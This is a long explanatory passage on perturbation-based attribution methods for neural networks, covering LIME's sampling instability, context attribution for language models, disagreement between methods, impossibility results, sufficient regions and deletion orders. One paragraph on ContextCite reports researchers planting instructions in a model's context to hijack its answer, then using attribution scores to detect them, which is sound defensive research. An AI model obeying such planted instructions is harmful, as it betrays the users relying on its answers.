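Each run of LIME draws new masks, so a second run can return a different explanation. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME repeatedly on one case from a breast cancer dataset, using the same random forest each time. The runs selected different features and ranked even the top three in different orders.

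The coefficients vary between runs because the linear surrogate does not fit the model's output exactly, so each random sample of masks gives a slightly different best fit. The model always returns the same output for the same perturbed copy, and if that output were exactly linear in the parts, any sufficiently varied set of masks would give the same coefficients. With equal weights, the typical error of a coefficient in the four-patch example is about 0.4/√n after n random masks. After 100 masks this is 0.04, so a single run might give 0.24 for one patch and 0.17 for another, although their exact coefficients are equal.

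Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because distant copies have little weight. But downweighting copies also leaves fewer of them to determine the fit. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows. The number their proof requires is proportional to d⁷ and to e^(4/σ²), and at the default width the second factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. They acknowledge that the guarantee is poor for narrow kernels. This is a worst-case bound, so real runs may need far fewer copies.

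*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) explained classifiers of film reviews with LIME's usual 5,000 samples and then varied the number. Below about 4,000, slight changes in the number produced significantly different explanations. More samples help, but *S-LIME* points out that it is difficult to know how many are enough without repeated runs, so it introduces a version of LIME that determines the number adaptively. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that running the network takes up most of the time. Using fewer queries is the obvious way to save time, but it makes the inconsistency worse. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable but does not reduce its error. Someone who wants to rely on a ranking can repeat the run with several seeds and disregard differences that do not persist.

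### Attributing a language model's answer to its context

Researchers have more recently used linear surrogates to explain language models that answer questions from documents in the prompt. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) ask which sentences of the context led the model to produce a given statement. These sentences may not support the statement, because the model may have misread them.

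Their method keeps each sentence with probability one half, deletes the others, and computes the probability p that the model would still produce the original statement. After a number of such queries, it uses Lasso to fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because log-odds can take any value, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The fit gives all masks equal weight because it uses no kernel.

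In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and the method used 32 queries. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 coefficients from 32 outputs. Lasso can if most of them are zero, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer about Antarctica, and removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects, as a linear model requires. When a document states the same fact twice, the effects will not add up, and each sentence's coefficient will overstate the effect of removing that sentence alone.

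They tested the scores on up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks by removing the highest-scored sentences and measuring how much less probable the statement became. With 32 queries, the method matched or outperformed scores based on attention and gradients, and also leave-one-out, which needs a query for every sentence. They also planted instructions in the context to hijack the answer. The planted text received the highest score more than 95% of the time, which suggests the scores could help find such attacks.

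Drawing the masks at random uses many queries on sentences that turn out not to matter. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) choose each mask based on earlier results. They maintain a probability distribution over the coefficients, draw one set of coefficients from it, and keep the sentences whose drawn coefficients are positive. They then use the model's output for this context to update the distribution. The method continues to test a sentence whose coefficient is uncertain, including it in some contexts and leaving it out of others, but soon stops including one that clearly lowers the output.

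On questions that require facts from several documents, Pan and colleagues removed the top-scored sentence and measured the fall in the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. With 40 queries, the fall was 0.52 for their method, 0.48 for KernelSHAP and 0.43 for ContextCite. On a separate set of 200 questions, their method's top-scored sentence was one that people had marked as a supporting fact in 78% of cases, against 68% for KernelSHAP. The advantage depends on the number of queries. With 100 queries, removing KernelSHAP's top five sentences lowered the log-probability by 0.75, slightly more than the 0.73 for theirs. Pan and colleagues accept that methods which explore more broadly may do better when it is easy to run many queries, because theirs can settle too early on a set of sentences that is not the best.

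## Whether an attribution value has a clear meaning

The four methods applied to the four-patch image used the same network, the same patches and exact outputs, but they produced three different rankings of the patches.

| Method | Patches 1–3, each | Patch 4 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.2 | Patch 4 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | All equal |
| RISE | 0.9 | 0.9 | All equal |
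| Shapley values | 0.267 | 0.2 | Patches 1–3 |

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all give patch 4 a score of 0.2. Patch 4 adds 0.2 to the output whichever other patches are visible, so all three methods measure the same effect. A striped patch adds either 0.8 or nothing, depending on which others are visible, and the methods weight these two cases differently. RISE scores are higher because they are average outputs rather than changes in the output.

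Treating the three striped patches as a single part would remove the disagreement, because occlusion, LIME and Shapley values would all give 0.8 to the stripes and 0.2 to the head. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one number per feature cannot describe even some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. Its networks learn these groups during training.

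### The complaint

Wang and Wang object that a reader can learn from a higher value only that a part is "somewhat important", and must interpret the values further before they are useful. They prefer an order of deletion, whose meaning they consider clear. They did not test this objection on readers, but the example gives it some support. Someone who knows only that patch 1 has an importance of 0.267 cannot tell what will happen if they cover it.

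A score of zero can be just as unclear. In *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) describe a model with three features that outputs 1 if x₁ − x₂ is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1, 1) and the reference input is (0, 0, 0). Replacing any combination of features with zeros leaves the output at 0, so v is 0 for all eight sets, and no summary of v could separate x₁ from x₃. Both features score 0, but raising x₁ to 3 would change the output, while the model never uses x₃. The zeros are correct for this reference input, but they don't show that the model ignores x₁. Chen, Cai and colleagues propose scoring a feature by the probability that changing it is both necessary and sufficient to change the output, which requires looking at other inputs too.

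### Why values differ

Some attribution values differ because the methods measure different things, so both values can be correct. Occlusion measures how the output changes when patch 1 alone is removed, while Shapley values divide the whole output among the patches.

Other differences come from units. Han and colleagues show that, for a linear model, plain gradients return each feature's weight, while LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion return the weight multiplied by the feature's value. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.01 to an applicant's score for every thousand dollars of income and 0.1 for every year in the current job. If an applicant earns 40 thousand dollars and has been in the job for one year, the gradients for income and job tenure are 0.01 and 0.1, but the occlusion values with a reference of zero are 0.4 and 0.1. The ranking flips because the gradient measures the change in score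 per unit of a feature, while occlusion measures the feature's total contribution to the score.

The settings of a single method can matter as much as the choice of method. LIME gave each striped patch 0.2 with equal weights and 0.05 with its default ones. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of integrated gradients in which changing the reference from zero to the average input could reverse the sign of most features' values. (A later section examines what to put in place of a removed part.)

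Finally, attribution values can differ because of estimation error, as when LIME runs draw different masks. More queries would remove this difference but none of the others.

Sarpong and Commey suggest checking for such causes before reporting that two methods disagree. They recommend confirming that both methods explain the same output and use the same parts, comparing their reference values and ways of simulating absence, and measuring each method's sampling error against a larger run. A difference counts as substantive only if it remains after these checks. In the four-patch example, occlusion and Shapley values still differ after all of them, so a substantive disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either method is wrong.

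### Disagreement in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They considered two methods to disagree if the top features, their order or their signs differed, but not if only the values did. Twenty-four said that values from different methods are not directly comparable. In effect, they were using the values as signed rankings, which contain much less information than the values appear to.

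The researchers then measured how well six methods agreed on four datasets. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP and four based on gradients. Agreement varied greatly with the kind of data:

- For a network that rated criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants.
- For a classifier of news sentences, two methods usually gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words.
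- For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had an average rank correlation of 0.90.

Estimation error probably explains little of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized or used far more samples than earlier work recommends. The agreement on photographs may be partly due to the choice of parts. The researchers used hand-drawn outlines of objects as superpixels, so each image had few parts, and views of the same object seldom fell into different parts.

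Differences in units explain another part of the pattern. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed closely with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Han and colleagues derive the same division for linear models, where the first pair returns the weights and the second returns the weights multiplied by the inputs.

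Han and colleagues trace disagreement between methods in general to the altered inputs each method uses. Their result about LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion also covers the four gradient methods in the disagreement study. SmoothGrad, for instance, fits a linear model to copies of the input with random noise added, and integrated gradients fits one to copies scaled evenly towards zero.

They also tested how well the methods identify unimportant features, using a network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed, with a smaller change being better. Which methods did best depended on the type of alteration. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients did best when the features were set to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added.

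*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains networks so that different attribution methods agree more when explaining them, and lets the developer control the degree of agreement. Users see fewer conflicting explanations, but they still don't learn what the values mean, and two methods can agree on values that don't answer the user's question.

### How people choose and read values

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the same prediction about a defendant to 25 researchers and practitioners. In 68% of the responses, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradients multiplied by the input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory, reputation or date of publication, and another third concerned whether the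 explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and 36% described no way of resolving them.

This study shows what people trust, but it did not test whether they read the values correctly. The misreadings of SHAP values mentioned earlier suggest that many data scientists do not. Experts also make doubtful inferences in published papers. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. But opposite effects that cancel out can also give a value near zero. Sarpong and Commey found applied papers which state that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution value. No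 standard method supports that reading without strong extra assumptions.

### What a value cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether a user can infer from a feature's attribution value how the model's output responds to a change in that feature. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know whether a higher income would help. A doctor may want to know whether a model that reads X-rays is sensitive to a watermark.

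Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness, also called the efficiency axiom, means that the values add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the reference inputs. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's value depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Occlusion and RISE are not complete, and neither is LIME in general, so the theorem does not apply to them.

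The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and some reference inputs lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
- The possible models include every one that shows the behaviour in question within that range and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model has both that behaviour and that number as its attribution value. Now suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the value alone which of two behaviours a model has. The rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability that it detects the second behaviour in a model that has it, and its specificity is the lowest probability that it correctly rejects it in a model that has the first. The theorem states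 that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin.

A feature's attribution value may not show how the model would respond to a change in that feature. In an invented example, a lender's model has one feature, income, on a scale from 0 to 1. The applicant is at 0.5, and the reference applicants are spread evenly over the scale. With only one feature, completeness requires its value to equal f(0.5) minus the average output for the reference applicants. The value is 0 for f(x) = x, f(x) = 1 − x and f(x) = 0.5, because both amounts are 0.5 in each case. Yet a higher income would raise the first model's output, lower the second's and leave the third's unchanged. Changing a model's outputs only for incomes far from 0.5 can also change the value without affecting how the model responds to a small raise for this applicant.

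So a positive value does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a value of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. The theorem limits what anyone can infer from one method's values without knowing more about the model. It does not compare methods, so it does not show that they must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey read it that way.

It is also a worst-case result, and it concerns changing a continuous feature rather than removing a patch. But removing patches has a similar problem, because the Shapley values are the same for a network that needs all three striped patches and one that needs any one of them.

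To see whether the problem goes beyond the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution values could predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds noise instead of removing parts sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing. These results are strong evidence against using SHAP to advise a loan applicant, but the image results may not carry over to most perturbation explanations, which use patches or superpixels much larger than a single pixel.

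A value may also reveal little about the model's predictions for other people. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it lets the reader rule out some pattern of predictions, on a random sample of cases, that the original prediction alone left possible. They prove that SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative if the depth has a known limit.

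The proof uses the fact that, apart from the model's average output, SHAP values depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the case being explained. When features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such an input. A deep enough tree can therefore give the sampled cases any predictions without changing its outputs for the inputs that SHAP uses.

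The result holds even for models that add up a separate function of each feature, where each SHAP value is exactly that feature's contribution minus its average contribution. A value can thus be exact for one applicant without supporting any certain conclusion about the next. Günther and colleagues argue that no local explanation of this kind can reliably describe an arbitrarily complex model, so they do not blame the algorithms. They suggest adding information about how simple or stable the model is. Their theorems cover only tabular data.

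### The case for exact definitions

Supporters of attribution values can answer that the numbers are not vague at all. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, give this answer a mathematical basis. They consider methods that are linear in a stronger sense, where the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions, and that change little if the model's outputs change little everywhere. For continuous models whose features lie between 0 and 1, they use a classical theorem to show that every such value is a weighted total of the model's outputs:

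φ(x, f)ⱼ = ∫ f(y) dμ(y)

Here f is the model, x the input and j the feature. The weighting μ depends on x and j but not on f, and some of its weights may be negative.

In the four-patch example, the integral becomes a sum over 16 outputs. For patch 1, occlusion gives a weight of 1 to the full image, −1 to the image without patch 1, and 0 to the other 14. RISE gives 1/8 to each of the eight images that keep patch 1. Equal-weight LIME does the same and also gives −1/8 to each of the eight that lack it. Anyone who knows the weights knows exactly what the value measures. (LIME loses this property when it first selects a few parts with Lasso, because the selection depends on the model's outputs.)

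Taimeskhanov and Garreau also argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that a stable method that satisfies completeness and linearity, and gives zero to unused features, must stay close to the gradient times the distance from the reference input when the model is nearly linear. They keep only linearity and start from the simplest models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. They choose scores for these models and add them up to score any continuous model. One choice gives each feature the average output with that feature held at its present value, much as RISE scores a part of the input by averaging over masks that keep it. Other choices lead to other existing methods. The approach defines each value exactly, but it does not single out one value as the importance of a feature.

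For Sarpong and Commey, the fault therefore lies in incomplete reporting. They argue that dependence on the reference value is correct behaviour, and becomes a failure only when researchers do not state the reference or present their result as the only possible one. They propose that any study using attribution values should report ten items:

1. The model and the output that the values explain.
2. The parts, and any scaling, smoothing or clipping of the values before display.
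3. The reference value or values.
4. The way of simulating a part's absence.
5. The masks, orders or path that the method uses.
6. The axioms it satisfies and those it does not.
7. The number of samples, the random seeds and the estimated error.
8. The result of a check that the explanation changes when one randomises the model's weights or its training labels.
9. A measure of how well the values match the model's behaviour, and one of how stable they are.
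10. The known ways in which the method can fail in this setting.

A report might state that patch 1's average contribution to the probability of "zebra" over all 24 orders is 0.267, with black in place of absent patches. This is much better than a bare number or an unlabelled heatmap, because it answers the objection that the value has no specific meaning and would prevent most confusion about units and settings. But a reader with the full report still cannot tell whether covering patch 1 would lower the probability by 0.8 or leave it unchanged. Better reporting cannot fix this, because the limit comes from the choice to summarize the contributions as an average.

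### Testing values by their predictions

A more useful test is whether a reader can use the values to predict a specified change in output. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure of this called infidelity. When parts of the input are removed, the predicted fall in output is the sum of their values, and infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual falls. The table compares some predicted falls in the four-patch example. It omits RISE, whose scores are not changes in output.

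| Patches removed | Actual fall | Occlusion | LIME, equal weights | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.267 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.533 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All four | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Occlusion is exact until all the stripes are removed, and Shapley values are exact for the stripes as a group and for the whole image. Averaged over all 16 masks, the squared error is 0.08 for occlusion and LIME, and 0.133 for Shapley values. The lowest possible error is 0.048, which comes from giving every patch a value of 0.12. None of these methods produces that list. With a different selection of removals, a different list would have the lowest error, so the test is meaningful only if someone first states which changes matter.

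A reader who has only one change in mind can more simply make that change and run the network. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this, and prove that enough direct queries can reliably detect sensitivity to a feature if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. If the output can change no faster than the feature, their formula gives five queries a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in output when one feature varies by up to 5%. Testing ten features at once takes roughly 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%. Attribution values are therefore most useful when a few numbers can replace many queries, which requires them to predict the effects of many different changes fairly well.

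Researchers could run the same test with people by showing one group the values and another group only a ranking, then asking both to predict the output after a specified set of parts is removed. If the first group did no better, the values would have added nothing to the ranking. The test also applies to explanations without scores. Someone who reports a region predicts that the output will stay high when only that region is visible, which a single query can check.

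## Explaining with a region instead of scores

An explanation can name a region, meaning a set of parts, instead of scoring every part. It then claims either that the output stays high when only the region is visible or that the output falls sharply when the region is removed. A region that keeps the output high on its own is called sufficient.

Supporters prefer such claims because anyone who can run the network can check them. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, call their method testable for this reason. A rival method had highlighted the back bumper in a photograph of a truck. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, so the network did not depend on it. Their method picked out a spoon instead of the jar of sauce in a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce". When they blurred each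 by hand, the spoon mattered more, probably because the training photographs for that label contained more spoons than jars.

### The deletion and preservation games

Fong and Vedaldi search for regions in two ways. Their deletion game looks for a small region whose removal lowers the output sharply, and their preservation game looks for a small region that keeps the output high. In the notation used so far, the two games are

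deletion: choose R to minimise v(N without R) + λ · |R|

preservation: choose S to maximise v(S) − λ · |S|

The penalty weight λ sets how much each additional part must change the output to be included in the region. Without the penalty, the deletion game could remove the whole image and the preservation game could keep all of it.

Trying every region would take too long, so Fong and Vedaldi let the mask take any value between 0 and 1 at each point, with intermediate values meaning partial blurring. The output then changes smoothly with the mask, and gradient descent can adjust all the mask values together, in 300 steps for the network they used. Some early masks had fine swirls along the rim of a cup, which changed the network's output without hiding the cup. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi used a coarse mask, shifted it randomly by a few pixels during the search, and added a second penalty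 for abrupt changes in the mask.

The result depends on λ, as the four-patch example shows:

| Penalty weight λ | Preservation game keeps | Deletion game removes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | One striped patch and patch 4 | All four patches |
| 0.2 to 0.267 | One striped patch | Patches 1–3 |
| 0.267 to 0.8 | One striped patch | Nothing |
| Above 0.8 | Nothing | Nothing |

Someone who sees only the final mask cannot tell whether it is small because the network needs little evidence or because λ was large. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) make this criticism of the earlier method in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. The earlier method adds an output, an area and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit, so there is no clear way to compare masks made with different weights.

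### Fixing the area in advance

Their alternative, the extremal perturbation, takes the area out of the trade-off. For a given area a, such as 10% of the image, they look for the region S_a that gives the highest output among all sufficiently smooth masks of that area. They then increase the area until the output reaches a chosen threshold:

a* = the smallest a for which v(S_a) ≥ threshold

In the four-patch example, the best region covering a quarter of the image gives 0.8, and the best covering half gives 1.0. A threshold of 0.8 therefore selects one patch, and a threshold of 1.0 selects two. The threshold is still a choice, but it is in the same units as the output, and a reader can understand it without knowing how the search works.

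An exact solution would also establish that every smaller region falls short of the threshold. In practice the claim is weaker, because gradient descent may miss the best mask. Fong and colleagues also tried only six areas, between 5% and 80% of the image, so "smallest" means the smallest of those six that reached the threshold.

The method holds the area fixed by sorting the mask's values, comparing them with a list of zeros and ones that matches the target area, and penalising any difference as heavily as the computation allows. This penalty also has a weight, but the weight has little effect on which mask the method finds, because the mask has to meet the area target almost exactly.

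For a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole photograph. But across the ImageNet validation images, for areas below a*, a larger area scored at least as high as a smaller one in 98.45% of cases.

Both methods need gradients, so they require more access to the model than occlusion or LIME. Fong and Vedaldi still call theirs model-agnostic because it does not depend on a particular network design.

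### Searching with queries alone

Other methods find sufficient regions without gradients. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divide a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and search for minimal sets of patches that keep the network confident. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a set must keep at least 90% of the network's confidence on the full image, and the method uses beam search, which extends only the most promising sets at each step.

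Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, use a tool called ReX that works with individual pixels:

1. Divide the image into four parts and run the network with every combination of them covered.
2. Subdivide the parts in the combinations that keep the original class, and test again.
3. Repeat from different random divisions, 20 times by default, and rank the pixels by how much they contributed to successful combinations.
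4. Starting from a blank image, add pixels in that order until the network returns its original class.

They applied ReX to 15 image classifiers. The average region covered between 5% of the image, for a ConvNext model, and 25%, for an Inception model. All 15 models had larger regions on average for photographs they misclassified. But ReX requires only that the original class come first again, possibly with very low confidence, so these regions can be much smaller than a 90% rule would allow. (Some are so small that a person may see nothing meaningful in them, which a later section takes up.)

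One query can confirm that a region is sufficient, but not that it is the smallest. Showing that a six-patch region of a 7 × 7 grid is the smallest would require ruling out all of the about 1.9 million sets of five patches. Kelly and colleagues therefore describe their regions as only approximately minimal.

### Regions with a guarantee

The checks so far use a single reference value for the hidden parts. Formal methods instead prove that the network's predicted class stays the same for every permitted change outside the region. They use a verifier, a program that uses the network's weights to calculate limits on its output over a range of inputs.

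Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, define a region S as sufficient if the class is the same for every input x′ such that

x′ᵢ = xᵢ for each part i in S, and |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every other part j

They call a sufficient region minimal if dropping any part would make it insufficient, and minimum if no other sufficient region has fewer parts. A minimal region is not always minimum. In one of their examples, features 2 and 3 together form a minimal region, but feature 1 alone is also sufficient.

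The usual procedure starts with every pixel fixed and tries to free them one at a time, keeping a pixel fixed only if the verifier cannot prove that the class would stay the same without it. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) speeds this up by merging neurons that behave similarly into a smaller network, whose output is a range guaranteed to contain the original output. A region proved sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original. If the proof fails because the range is too wide, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

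The networks were small by current standards. The one for handwritten digits had seven hidden layers of 200 neurons. With merging, an explanation took about two minutes for a digit (3.5 minutes without), 20 minutes for a small colour photograph (31 minutes without) and 2.8 hours for a traffic sign (6.5 hours without).

FAME saves time by freeing many pixels at once. Testing pixels separately can miss their joint effect, so Boumazouza and colleagues add up the worst-case effects of all the pixels in the group. On a small residual network with five convolutional layers, the main search took about 32 minutes per image. It freed an average of 476 of 1,024 pixels, while the full procedure freed only 241, so the remaining region averaged more than half the image in both cases.

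The permitted changes are also tiny. Bassan and colleagues used an ε of 0.01 for digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for colour photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. These proofs therefore cover slight changes in shade, but not blacking out the rest of the picture.

The region grows as larger changes are allowed. For the digits, raising ε from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average region from 59 to 219 of the 784 pixels. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) allowed changes of 0.25 on a network trained to be easy to verify, with about 230,000 activations. For one digit, the guaranteed region covered so much of the image that they considered it uninformative. They therefore distinguish the pixels for which the verifier found a change of class from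 those for which it ran out of time.

Bassan and colleagues also tested regions from Anchors and SIS, two methods that check sufficiency by sampling. On each of the three datasets, at most 25% of these regions met the formal definition. This is good evidence that sampling cannot replace a proof, but the regions might still pass a different test, in which the other pixels are covered.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) reports that verifiers still do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, so guarantees are not yet available for the largest ones. It also reports that finding a minimum region is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general networks. Such problems are thought to be harder than NP-complete ones, because one has to search through the regions and, for each, through all the permitted changes.

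### Several regions for one image

Suppose an explanation of the four-patch image has to keep the output at 0.8 or more. Patch 1, patch 2 or patch 3 is enough on its own, and nothing in the definition favours one of these equally small answers. A user who receives only "patch 1" is correctly told that it is sufficient, but may wrongly conclude that the network ignored the other stripes.

If we ask what to remove to push the output below 0.8, the only answer is all three striped patches. This answer shows the redundancy that the first one does not show, but it depends on the threshold. If the threshold is raised slightly, to 0.9, removing patch 4, the head, is enough.

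Real images often have several sufficient regions too. Shitole and colleagues found about two per image on average when the regions could not overlap, and about five when they could share one patch. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports more than one region for about 30% of 5,000 photographs, again allowing one shared patch. If both results come from similar images, a minority of photographs must have many regions each to bring the average to five.

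The region a user sees can depend on chance. Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, produce masks with a second, small network. It takes a pixel's position and the desired area, and returns the mask's value at that position. They train it from scratch for each image in about three minutes, using essentially the same objective as extremal perturbations. For some photographs, starting the small network from different random weights led to plausible masks that did not overlap at all, even though the classifier was the same. Byra and Skibbe show examples but do not report how often this happens.

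This also complicates comparisons between models. Kelly and colleagues show a seashell for which one network's region is far from the others'. The networks may rely on different parts of the shell, but each may also have several sufficient regions, and ReX displayed only the highest-ranked one.

One remedy is to search for several regions. Byra and Skibbe repeat the search with a penalty for overlap with earlier masks. For a photograph of a boat, successive masks covered parts of the boat, then the water and the sky. On 752 ImageNet photographs, the average share of the mask that lay on the labelled object fell from 68% for the first mask to 42% for the second and 30% for the third. The later masks are useful for finding a network that recognises boats by their surroundings. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) also presents a tool that searches for several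 explanations, and argues that a single one can miss subtle classification errors. Shitole and colleagues arrange the regions in a graph that shows how the confidence changes as patches are removed from each. These displays are more complete, but the user has to read several regions instead of one.

### Rankings inside and outside the region

A region divides the parts into two groups but does not rank them within either group. At a threshold of 0.8, the region "patch 1" excludes patches 2, 3 and 4 alike, although patch 2 could replace patch 1 and patch 4 could not. At a threshold of 1.0, the region "patches 1 and 4" does not show that patch 1 contributes 0.8 and patch 4 only 0.2.

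Fong and colleagues recover some of this information by showing masks of increasing area. At 5% of the image, the mask for a banjo covers the fretboard and the mask for an elephant covers a tusk. Larger masks cover more of the object. But they compute each mask separately, so a pixel in the 5% mask may be missing from the 10% mask. The masks would rank the parts consistently only if each one contained the one before it, and they would then amount to an order of deletion.

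## Explaining with a deletion order instead of scores

A deletion order is a sequence for removing all the parts of an input. Researchers first used such orders to grade explanations, by removing parts in the order of their attribution values and watching how quickly the output fell. Wang and Wang propose TRACE (trajectory importance), a framework that searches for the order that does best on this test and reports that order as the explanation, instead of scores.

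### The deletion test

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted to compare heatmaps without asking people which one looked right, because a classifier may rely on things a person would not expect. They treated a heatmap as an ordering of locations in the image, and tested it by destroying those locations one at a time, the most relevant first. If the heatmap is good, the classifier's output falls steeply. Each location was a square of 9 by 9 pixels, which they overwrote with random colours. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they considered the order of the less relevant squares unimportant. The output fell furthest for layer-wise relevance propagation, which they had helped to develop.

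Later versions usually continue until no part is left. If r is a ranking of the d parts, the result of most-important-first deletion (MoRF) is the sum of the outputs along the way:

MoRF(r) = Σ from k = 0 to d of v(N without the top k parts)

A low sum is good. Least-important-first deletion (LeRF) runs in the opposite direction:

LeRF(r) = Σ from k = 0 to d of v(N without the bottom k parts)

Here a high sum is good, because removing unimportant parts should leave the output intact for as long as possible. Many papers divide the sum by the number of terms and call the result the area under the curve. The division does not affect comparisons between rankings of the same parts.

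MoRF and LeRF define importance differently, although they look symmetrical. Under MoRF, parts are important if the output falls when they are missing, whereas under LeRF they are important if the output stays high when they remain. The two tests thus extend the deletion and preservation games to regions of every size.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced an insertion test, which starts with no parts and adds the most important ones first. It uses the same inputs as LeRF in reverse order. Suppose a method ranks the four patches of the running example 1, 4, 2, 3, from most to least important. LeRF deletes patch 3, then 2, then 4, so the network receives patches {1, 2, 4}, then {1, 4}, then {1}. Insertion gives it {1}, then {1, 4}, then {1, 2, 4}. Both tests also include the full and the empty image, so they add up the same five outputs. In general, deleting the k least important parts leaves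 the d − k most important. Wang and Wang use this fact to prove that the two tests are equivalent. By the same argument, inserting the least important parts first gives the MoRF sum.

The proof assumes that both tests use the same reference value, but they often don't. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant colour but start insertion from a blurred copy of the image. They use the blurred copy because an oval region inserted on a plain background might look like a balloon. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) follow the same convention in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, and note that the exact relation between insertion and deletion results holds only when both tests use the same replacement.

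### Rankings and permutations

The deletion test uses the attribution values only to sort the features. Wang and Wang give the example of four features with the values 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, whose order from least to most important is 1, 4, 3, 2. The values 1, 100, 3 and 2 would give the same order, and therefore the same result, although a reader would take them to mean that the second feature matters far more than the others combined.

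Zhou and Shah had already described this property. They call a metric value-agnostic if it gives the same result for any two explanations that rank the parts in the same order. For an input with d parts, such a metric can give at most d! different results, so one could in principle find the best explanation by trying every ranking.

Wang and Wang group lists of values into equivalence classes, where two lists are equivalent if they sort the parts in the same order. The classes correspond one to one to the d! permutations of the d parts. Each list sorts the parts in exactly one way, so each class has one permutation. Every permutation also has a class, because giving the part in position i the value i produces a list with that order. Finding the best of infinitely many lists therefore only requires searching a finite set of orders, such as the 24 orders of four patches.

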